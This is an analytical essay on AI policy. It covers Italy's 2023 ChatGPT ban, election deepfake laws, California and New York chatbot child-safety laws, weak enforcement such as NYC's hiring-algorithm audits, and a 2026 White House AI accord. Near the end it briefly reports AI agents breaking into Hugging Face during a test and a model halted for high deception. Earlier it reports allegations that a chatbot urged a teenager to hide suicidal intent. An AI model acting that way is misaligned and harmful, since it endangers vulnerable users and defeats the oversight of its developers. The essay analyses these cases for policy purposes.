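On March 20, 2023, a bug let a few ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2023). Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users.

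The regulator, rather than the public, initiated the urgent investigation, which followed the breach and months of media coverage (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*). It gave four reasons for the order: OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, it had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms barred children under 13.

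Italy's ban on ChatGPT began suddenly and did not apply in neighboring countries, so economists used it as a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with 6,407 users in Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban, then recovered. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

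That 50% drop is a poor summary of the ban's effects, since it describes one measure in a draft that the economists later replaced. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before and after the ban began. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect on output, except that Italians resolved fewer of the bugs and tasks listed on their projects. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The economists suggested that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, or that it had distracted them.

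A longer study, *Beyond Code* by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. It followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including all four weeks of the ban. Italian productivity fell by 6.4%, and beginners' productivity fell the most. Both findings could be true if programmers worked faster for a few days without ChatGPT's errors and then missed its help. The gain that Kreitmeir and Raschky measured was already shrinking by the third day. The longer study is the better guide to how a lasting ban would have affected productivity in 2023. The ban did harm outside programming as well. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

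Italians quickly looked for ways around the block, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. In their first draft, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that the ban raised VPN searches by 52 percentage points on Google's relative scale on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%, but use of Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed. These figures don't show how many people regained access to ChatGPT. Anyone who regained access still gave OpenAI their data. Programmers could also legally keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology.

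The ban worked better as a way to make OpenAI change its practices. Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the conditions for lifting it, most of them due by April 30. OpenAI had to explain its data processing before people signed up, name a valid legal basis for training on users' data, and let people correct or delete false information about themselves and object to the use of their data. It also had to ask users their age, plan a stronger age check and pay for a publicity campaign. ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28 with changes that OpenAI had not offered in March. *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) reports that the company had published more about its training data, added an age check at sign-up and given users across the European Union a form to object to training on their data.

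The changes did not address every cause of the harm. None of the regulator's published conditions covered the security of stored conversations, which the breach had exposed. The first age check relied on the age a child typed in. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noted that nobody had settled whether OpenAI had lawfully collected the data it had already used for training.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had not put proper age verification in place or run the publicity campaign. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court ruled that the case belonged to Ireland's regulator because OpenAI had opened an Irish subsidiary, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026).

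The ban was only partly effective at keeping Italians' data from OpenAI, since it did not remove the data OpenAI already had. But it gave the Garante strong leverage to win new rights for users. The Garante might have won the same changes by setting a deadline and threatening a ban, which would have spared Italian programmers the interruption, though OpenAI might not have moved as fast.

### Election deepfakes

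In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. A New Orleans street magician had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact. The same month, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying it. By the November election, about 20 states had laws on election deepfakes.

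In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later compared these fears with what had happened. They examined every case in WIRED's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. In half of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive voters. Some campaigns used AI to translate speeches, for example, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. For the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. According to the magazine Reason, it was never more than a few hundred dollars. One of the supposed deepfakes turned out to be a video of a hired actor.

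The database includes only cases that journalists noticed, so it could miss fakes that spread in private messages. The review also did not measure whether any of the fakes changed votes. Other evidence supports the review's findings, though. Bruce Schneier of Harvard told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's hurricane relief. A ban on fake videos would not have stopped either story. But the political scientist Daniel Schiff thought that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility, which can happen even when viewers know a video is fake.

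In California, politicians led the push for restrictions on deceptive election content. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a parody campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her qualifications. Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed bills that had already been before the legislature at the time. AB 2839 banned people from knowingly spreading materially deceptive content about candidates in the 120 days before an election. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content.

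Christopher Kohls, who had made the parody, sued. AB 2839 allowed parody only if it carried a label in letters at least as large as any others in the video, and Kohls said such a label would fill the screen. John Mendez, a federal judge, blocked most of the law in October 2024, a month before the election, comparing it to a hammer where the state needed a scalpel. In August 2025 he struck down both laws, ruling that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

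California defined the harm too broadly, covering jokes as well as harmful lies, and lost its bans on both. A law limited to false information about when, where and how to vote would have had a better chance in court and would still have covered calls like the one in New Hampshire. Older rules against faking caller ID also covered that call, and the Federal Communications Commission used them to fine the political consultant behind it $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges in 2025.

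Many states require a disclaimer on AI-made political ads instead of banning them. Disclaimers interfere less with speech, but experiments suggest that they do not work as legislators intended. In 2024 Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed about 1,000 people ads for fictional candidates, some with labels worded like those that Michigan and Florida require. The labels lowered people's opinion of the candidate who had made the ad, even when the AI use was harmless, and many people did not notice the labels. Candidates therefore have a reason to avoid harmless uses of AI, while someone who wants to deceive voters can leave the label off.

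Labels can also make people doubt accurate news. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed nearly 5,000 Americans and Britons news headlines, some labeled "AI-generated." People rated the labeled headlines as less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written them. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested stronger warnings in three experiments, showing people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing and telling some of them that the video was fake. Many of those who believed the warning still let the confession influence their judgment of the person's guilt.

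Evidence from the 2026 election cycle still does not support a broad ban. In October 2025 the Republican Senate campaign committee released a deepfake, with a small AI label, in which Senator Chuck Schumer appeared to speak a sentence he had actually given to a news site. A ban on false content might not cover a real quotation, and the video would have satisfied a labeling law. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), based on interviews in Taiwan and India, helps explain why campaigns use AI openly. It found that political consultants and influencers made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, to limit reputational and legal risks.

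A review of the 2026 midterms like the one of the 2024 elections would show whether deceptive fakes have become more common. It would also have to consider mass production, which Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates leave out. One fake video made without AI is cheap at $300, but a separate version for each of 5,000 towns would cost $1.5 million. AI could make those versions for very little, so if it does change elections, it may do so more through the number of fakes than their realism.

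### Chatbots and children

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from the Orlando area, died by suicide in 2024 after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Their families sued. The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots* summarizes the allegations, including that Sewell's chatbot drew him into a sexual attachment and that ChatGPT urged Adam to hide his intentions from his family. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

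These cases show how a chatbot could contribute to a suicide, but not how often it happens. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that more than a million users a week sent messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have had such thoughts anyway, since about one in five American high school students told a federal survey in 2023 that they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Counting deaths among users would not show how often chatbots contribute either. If more than 70% of American children use AI chatbots, as Senator Josh Hawley says, then more than 70% of the children who die by suicide would be users even if chatbots had no effect. To measure the harm, researchers would need to study conversation records or compare similar children who use different chatbots.

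Public pressure clearly mattered here, and much of it came from bereaved parents. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI a few months before a California state senator introduced SB 243 in January 2025. Garcia campaigned for the bill, and Newsom signed it that October. It requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users. When operators know that a user is a child, they must also remind the child every three hours that the chatbot is not human.

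On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that this might amount to a total ban, because no company could promise that its chatbot would never say something harmful. The child-safety group Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI filed a rival one. They agreed on a joint version in January 2026, but California's next rules came from the legislature instead.

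Those rules, in SB 1119, are named after Adam. Companies must assess a new companion chatbot's risks to children before releasing it and reduce any they find, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. By default, children can use a chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. They get no push notifications, and in most cases the chatbot keeps no memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* reports that independent auditors will check the companies.

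OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The company already had a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with built-in safeguards and parental controls. The law may therefore cost OpenAI less than rivals that have no such version, though that does not make the law worse for children.

| Measure | Main approach | Status on December 5, 2026 |
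|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Crisis protocol and reminders | Law since 2025, but SB 1119 replaces its rules for children |
| California AB 1064 | Near-ban for children | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
| California SB 1119 | Design duties, audits and a crisis protocol | Newsom signed it on September 10 |
| California SB 867 | Four-year ban on toys with chatbots | Newsom signed it in September |
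| New York's Article 48 | Ban on 12 chatbot features for children | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Federal GUARD Act | Ban on companion chatbots for children | Cleared a Senate committee in April, and expires in January 2027 unless it becomes law |

The GUARD Act would bar anyone under 18 from using companion chatbots. *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (Newsmax, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on April 30, with bereaved parents in the room. Senators had first corrected some of the original draft's overreach by requiring age verification only for companion chatbots instead of for every AI chatbot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still found important definitions unclear, according to *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (The Western Journal). General-purpose assistants are becoming more conversational,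 which makes them hard to distinguish from companions. A definition that excludes ChatGPT would miss the product that Adam used, while one that includes it would take homework help away from millions of children.

The best evidence on how people respond to age checks comes from pornography sites. David Lang and colleagues studied Google searches in American states that required websites to verify visitors' ages. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, searches for the largest that did not rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. Adults make many of those searches, so the figures don't measure what children did, but they suggest that an age ban on chatbots would send some children to companies that ignore the law and have weaker safeguards. A ban could also take away support. In a survey of 1,006 student users of the companion chatbot Replika, 3% said it had stopped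 them from thinking about suicide. This is weak evidence, because they were adults describing their own experience, but a small number of deaths is also weak evidence for a ban.

Design duties change how the chatbot behaves, so they act most directly on the harm the families allege. Companies can make such changes. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an update had raised the share of ChatGPT's answers that met the company's standards in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm from 77% to 91%. Much less evidence supports the specific limits California chose, such as two hours a day. A time limit might protect a lonely child from an unhealthy attachment, but it might also end a conversation at a bad moment.

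New York's chatbot law shows how a design duty can be too broad. The law, which Governor Hochul signed on October 28, bans "flattery or sycophancy" toward children without defining either term, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. A chatbot that praises a child's essay might break the law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that vague categories could complicate enforcement (*New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026).

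One of New York's clearer rules bars chatbots from using what a child said about their health or well-being in an earlier session. The rule should make it harder for a chatbot to exploit a child's troubles, but it could be counterproductive because, read literally, it would also stop a chatbot from connecting a worrying message on Tuesday with another on Friday. California's default limit on memory raises a similar problem. Regulators could solve it by letting companies keep records of warning signs for safety purposes only.

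Crisis protocols are the cheapest measure and the easiest to pass, but a weak one may do little more than display a hotline number. If OpenAI's account is right, ChatGPT gave Adam that kind of advice more than 100 times. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and that is where a child in trouble is likely to need them. Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organization RAND put 30 questions about suicide to three leading chatbots, 100 times each. The chatbots did well on questions that clinicians rated as very low or very high risk, but were inconsistent on those in between. SB 1119 goes further than SB 243 by requiring companies to take specified steps when a threat is credible and imminent and, in certain cases, to tell a parent. Telling a parent gives an adult the chance to act, though some children may hide more if they know a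 parent could find out.

All three approaches work better if the company knows which users are children, but checking ages requires adults to give up some privacy. The GUARD Act would not let companies rely on a typed birth date. They would have to check a government ID or use another reliable method, limit the data they collect, and encrypt it in transit, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*. These protections would reduce the privacy risk but not eliminate it. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers had attacked one of its contractors and might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age.

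Companies can instead estimate age from how people use a service, as OpenAI does. Suppose a chatbot has 9 million adult users and 1 million children, and its system correctly identifies 90% of the children but mistakes 5% of the adults for children. Checking everyone's ID would mean collecting documents from up to 9 million adults. With estimation, only the 450,000 misjudged adults would have a reason to show ID, but 100,000 children would get the adult version. California lets companies avoid this choice by giving every user the protections meant for children, though a company is unlikely to do so if a two-hour limit would make adults leave.

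A law can lead to age checks without requiring them. The Kids Online Safety Act, a Senate bill on online platforms, explicitly does not require age verification. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, expects that some companies would verify ages anyway to determine whom they must protect, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. In June the House passed its own package without the Senate bill's duty of care, and the Senate bill's main sponsors said they would not accept the package. In the autumn Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote on the Senate bill, arguing that the duty of care would push platforms to remove lawful speech.

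Design duties look like the best of the three options for most children, with a crisis protocol as a backup and an age ban only for products built around sexual or romantic role-play. These duties need enforcement, which many AI rules lack. In New York, the attorney general can sue companies that break the state's law. States can also use existing laws, and in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection statutes. Trade groups like TechNet prefer enforcement to new legislation, but a lawsuit usually comes after a child has been harmed.

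### When to act before the evidence is complete

The strongest argument for acting early is that some harms cannot be undone. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Because it covers only cost-effective measures, this form of the precautionary principle does not justify a ban in response to every fear.

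Let p be the chance that a suspected harm is real, H the harm that would occur while researchers study it, and e the share of that harm a measure would prevent. Acting now is worthwhile if p × e × H is greater than the cost of the measure over the same period. Suppose there is a 25% chance that chatbots cause 40 suicides a year among children, and a safeguard would prevent half of them. The expected benefit is 0.25 × 0.5 × 40, or five lives a year. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the safeguard would be worthwhile if it cost less than about $65 million a year. The chatbot figures are invented, but the same reasoning can justify a measure even when the harm it targets is probably not real.

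Precaution can also count against a restriction. If the safeguard in the example were a ban that took away support that would have saved five children, the expected benefit would be zero before counting any other harms. Sunstein has long argued that the precautionary principle gives no guidance in such cases, because there are risks on both sides. This is a good objection to the principle's stronger versions, but it has less force against a measure that leaves the benefits in place, such as making a chatbot respond better to a suicidal teenager.

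A government that restricts a product and later learns it was safe can lift the restriction, though users will have lost the benefits in the meantime. It cannot reverse deaths that occur while it waits to restrict a dangerous product. But temporary measures can become permanent when nobody has a reason to revisit them, so an early restriction should have an end date and a plan to collect the missing evidence.

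Of the cases here, children's use of chatbots fits the argument best. Children could die, the conversation records suggest how that might happen, and companies can reduce the risk without withdrawing the product. The argument supports design duties and crisis protocols much more strongly than a federal age ban, which would reduce privacy more and deprive children of more support.

Italy's case was weaker because the suspected harms were mostly less severe, though data is hard to remove from a model once a company has trained on it. California's case for its deepfake laws was the weakest. An election is hard to rerun, but the laws restricted political speech just before one, when a mistaken restriction is also hard to undo. There was also already some evidence that the danger was smaller than people feared. The month Newsom signed the bills, researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute reported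 finding only 27 viral pieces of AI-made content across that summer's British, French and European Parliament elections.

California's four-year ban on chatbot toys comes close to the kind of policy this argument supports. Young children may be less able than teenagers to understand that a talking toy is not a friend, they lose little by waiting, and the ban has an end date. But researchers need to study how children respond to these toys before the ban ends, or legislators will have to decide again with no more evidence than they had in 2026.

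## Rules and pledges with little enforcement

Many responses to public concern require much less of companies than a ban does. In September 2026, as voters complained that data centers were raising their electricity bills, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The act would have required state regulators and some utilities to consider a rule making large data centers pay for the equipment that utilities build to serve them, but would have left them free to reject it.

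Fifty-seven senators voted to advance the bill, three short of the 60 it needed, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called it toothless, though almost every House Democrat had voted for it. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, saw some value in it because a regulator who rejected the rule would have to explain why in writing, and residents could use the proceeding to contest a utility's figures. But the bill exempted utilities in states that had already held such a proceeding, and Saunders thought this probably excused many utilities serving the places with the most data centers.

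### Why officials choose weak measures

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman explained why measures like this can satisfy voters. Most people have no time to follow what an agency does after a law passes. They want to know that someone is dealing with a threat, and a new law reassures them. Regulated companies have money at stake, so they keep meeting the officials who write the detailed rules. Edelman concluded that the public often gets reassurance while organized groups get the rules they want.

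Allan McConnell, another political scientist, examined why officials adopt placebo policies in *The use of placebo policies to escape from policy traps* (2020). Officials are in a trap when the public demands action on a problem whose causes are too difficult, expensive or disputed for them to address. They face political danger if they do nothing or if they try and fail. A placebo policy is a way out because it shows the government acting, even though it doesn't address the causes.

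AI lends itself to rules and pledges with little enforcement. Voters can see whether a data center has been built nearby, but they can't tell whether a company tested a model properly. Officials can announce a pledge quickly, while an inspectorate needs a budget every year and staff who could earn far more at the companies they inspect. Companies will also fight rules that are expensive to follow, but may publicly support cheap ones.

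The placebo theory is hard to verify because anyone can call a law they dislike a placebo, and officials seldom admit to wanting one. Some sincerely believe that light rules are best. Better evidence of their intent is whether, after announcing a rule, they pay for inspectors and fix the rule if it fails.

Other measures are weak because nobody yet knows how to carry them out. Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined four popular proposals and found technical and institutional limits to each:

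- Disclosure helps only if someone can verify what a company discloses and act on it.
- Registration requires a government to define which systems count, although developers constantly modify models and build new products on them.
- Licensing requires a regulator to decide whether a system is safe enough, without agreed tests of safety, and the cost of a license can protect large companies from smaller rivals.
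- Auditing requires common standards, access to company data, and auditors who can afford to displease the company that pays them.

Guha and colleagues also warned that a rule may not fit the harm it targets, or may serve one value at the expense of another. To check a hiring tool for racial bias, for example, an employer needs to know applicants' race, which many applicants would rather keep private.

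### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 uses two of these tools, auditing and disclosure. The City Council passed it in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, so it is better evidence of how such rules work than of how public alarm leads to them.

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. The city began enforcing these requirements in July 2023.

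The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination suit. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

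Employers can also decide that the law does not apply to them. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A company whose recruiters look at a score, a résumé and an interview can say that the score counts for no more than the résumé or the interview. Outsiders can't see how the company weighs them, and the company does not have to tell the city that it has decided the law does not apply.

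In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The researchers could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might use no such tool or might have decided its tool was exempt. They called this ambiguity "null compliance." Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results found reasons not to publish.

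The State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints and had received two in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software screened them, so few would think to complain. Those who did might not have got through, since 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the right department. The auditors also found at least 17 potential cases of noncompliance among 32 companies that the department had already checked, where it had found one.

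The fines are large enough to deter employers if they are enforced. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use is a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days could owe $374,000. If an audit cost $20,000 a year, skipping it would save money only if the chance of paying the full fine were below about 5%. With two complaints in two years, among many thousands of employers, the chance is far lower. Sending out inspectors would therefore achieve more than raising the fines.

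The original 2020 bill would have stopped vendors from selling unaudited tools, putting the duty on a few software companies that the city could easily find. The final law put it on employers instead. After it passed, businesses lobbied the department writing the detailed rules. Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. This closely resembles the sequence Edelman described, in which companies keep talking to the agency after the public stops watching.

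Some of the industry's objections were legitimate. The trade group BSA, whose members include Microsoft and Workday, argued that independent audits were not yet feasible because the auditing profession lacked standards, and Guha and colleagues made much the same point. But a lack of standards does not justify letting employers decide without explanation that the law doesn't apply to them. The city could require every large employer that screens applicants with software to file a one-page statement, which inspectors could check, on whether the law applies and why.

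### New York State's question about layoffs

Large employers in New York State must notify the state before a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the form has included a question about whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason. An employer that answers yes must specify the technology, such as AI. Bloomberg reported that by early 2026 about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices and none had answered yes.

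AI may still have caused some layoffs, because the employer judges the cause, nobody checks the answer, and answering yes invites bad publicity. Employers may give different answers to different audiences. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts that American employers publicly attributed to AI in 2025, though some of those employers may have wanted to look modern to investors. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce, then said that the 14,000 job cuts announced in October were not really driven by AI. Both statements could be true, because a company may cut jobs in expectation of what AI will do, or to pay for data centers.

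AI can also reduce employment without any layoffs. Suppose a bank needs 900 people to do what 1,000 did before, and 10% of its staff leave every year. If it replaces nobody for a year, it reaches 900 with no layoffs to report. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found signs of this pattern in American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Other economists dispute how much of this decline AI explains, but a form that covers only layoffs would not record it, whatever its cause.

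The question is therefore an ineffective source of information. It would become counterproductive if a legislator cited the zero as evidence that workers need no protection. The state could learn more by asking employers which tasks they have automated and comparing the answers with payroll records.

### The alarm of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed much greater public pressure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade," as Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports.

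Coxon's post on X prompted many similar warnings, according to Nautilus. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for companies to slow the development of new models until safeguards caught up. He thought the best way to do this was to regulate every frontier developer in the United States, with transparency rules, outside audits and independent evaluators working permanently inside the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right."

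The government was refusing the regulation that executives were now asking for. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that President Trump called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy." A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports his answer that rushing into an emergency session would lose the race with China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to go ahead and regulate themselves. Not all Republicans agreed, and Saunders noted that Governor Spencer Cox of Utah opposed a moratorium but wanted the federal government to play a much bigger role.

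Most voters thought AI was moving too fast, an election was weeks away, and the administration did not want to regulate, a situation close to the trap McConnell described. On September 29, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and reached an agreement.

### What the companies signed

Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with Trump. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes, it sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

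1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that it does not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

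The first layer targets the right cause, since models reached systems they were not supposed to reach in the summer's incidents. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. But the accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits, as PYMNTS pointed out. It also provides no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore choose its auditor, agree on the tests with it and keep the results private.

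*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), by former Federal Communications Commission chair Tom Wheeler, objects mainly that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler writes for Brookings, which lists Google and Meta among its donors, though his criticism does not favor them. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the accord was "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety on their own terms and sets no consequences for a breach. The governance researcher Luiza Jarovsky noted that the accord does not define terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, observed that it omits the slowdown the companies had wanted two weeks earlier.

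A former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks compared the accord with the agreements the committee negotiates, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the official objected to the statement that the signers "believe" each company "should" implement the controls, because nobody can prove it false. The accord's closing lines are firmer and include the words "each of our companies are committed to doing this," according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

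Reports differ on how much outside oversight the companies accepted. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reported that they had committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle. In the clause that The Western Journal quotes, the companies promise only to work with an external auditor or evaluator. An expert who works beside the engineers every day might stop a dangerous test that an auditor who visits once a year could only report afterwards.

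Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for the Cato Institute, called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left questions open. Sacks thought it far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. Aalok Mehta, a former Google policy official now at a Washington think tank, argued in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that companies have their own reasons to comply, since people who distrust AI are slower to use it and many employees are worried themselves. OpenAI showed that a company can restrain itself without a law when it stopped work on a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model showed high levels of deception. But it did so days before the accord, and Sanger wrote that many of the executives were already taking the steps they signed up to. If so, the accord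 will mostly affect companies that had done less.

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). This policy is clearly symbolic because it doesn't change any model, but it could still do harm. If the government calls all AI "super intelligence," voters may think Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence covers ordinary AI such as spam filters.

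### The bill that failed the same day

Earlier on September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, refused. The table takes the bill's terms from Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

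| | White House Accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards | The companies, at regular meetings | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Outside check | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | Government access to new models at least 45 days before release |
| Reports of problems | To a committee of the company's board | To the government within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |
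| Force | Voluntary | Mandatory |

Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii and a cosponsor, doubted that companies heading for the largest stock market launches in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He wanted a role for independent judges and said any federal standard should also address the patchwork of state AI laws. He also warned against legislating hastily, which had some merit because the bill did not yet have a number. The request for unanimous consent was partly a way to put the refusal on record.

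Cruz was also working on his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but Everett and Gold (2026) had reported that morning, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that those talks were at a standstill. The talks had stalled and Cruz had objected before the White House released the text, so the accord did not directly stop either bill, but it may have reduced the pressure to revive them. Johnson, who had been at the lunch, promoted the companies' principles when reporters asked about legislation.

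To work, Warner's bill would have needed a board with experts who could test a frontier model within 45 days and the authority to act on what they found. Without money for both, a mandatory review could end up like Local Law 144, which sets a clear duty but is enforced by an agency that found one violation where auditors found 17.

### Deadlines, and who could enforce them

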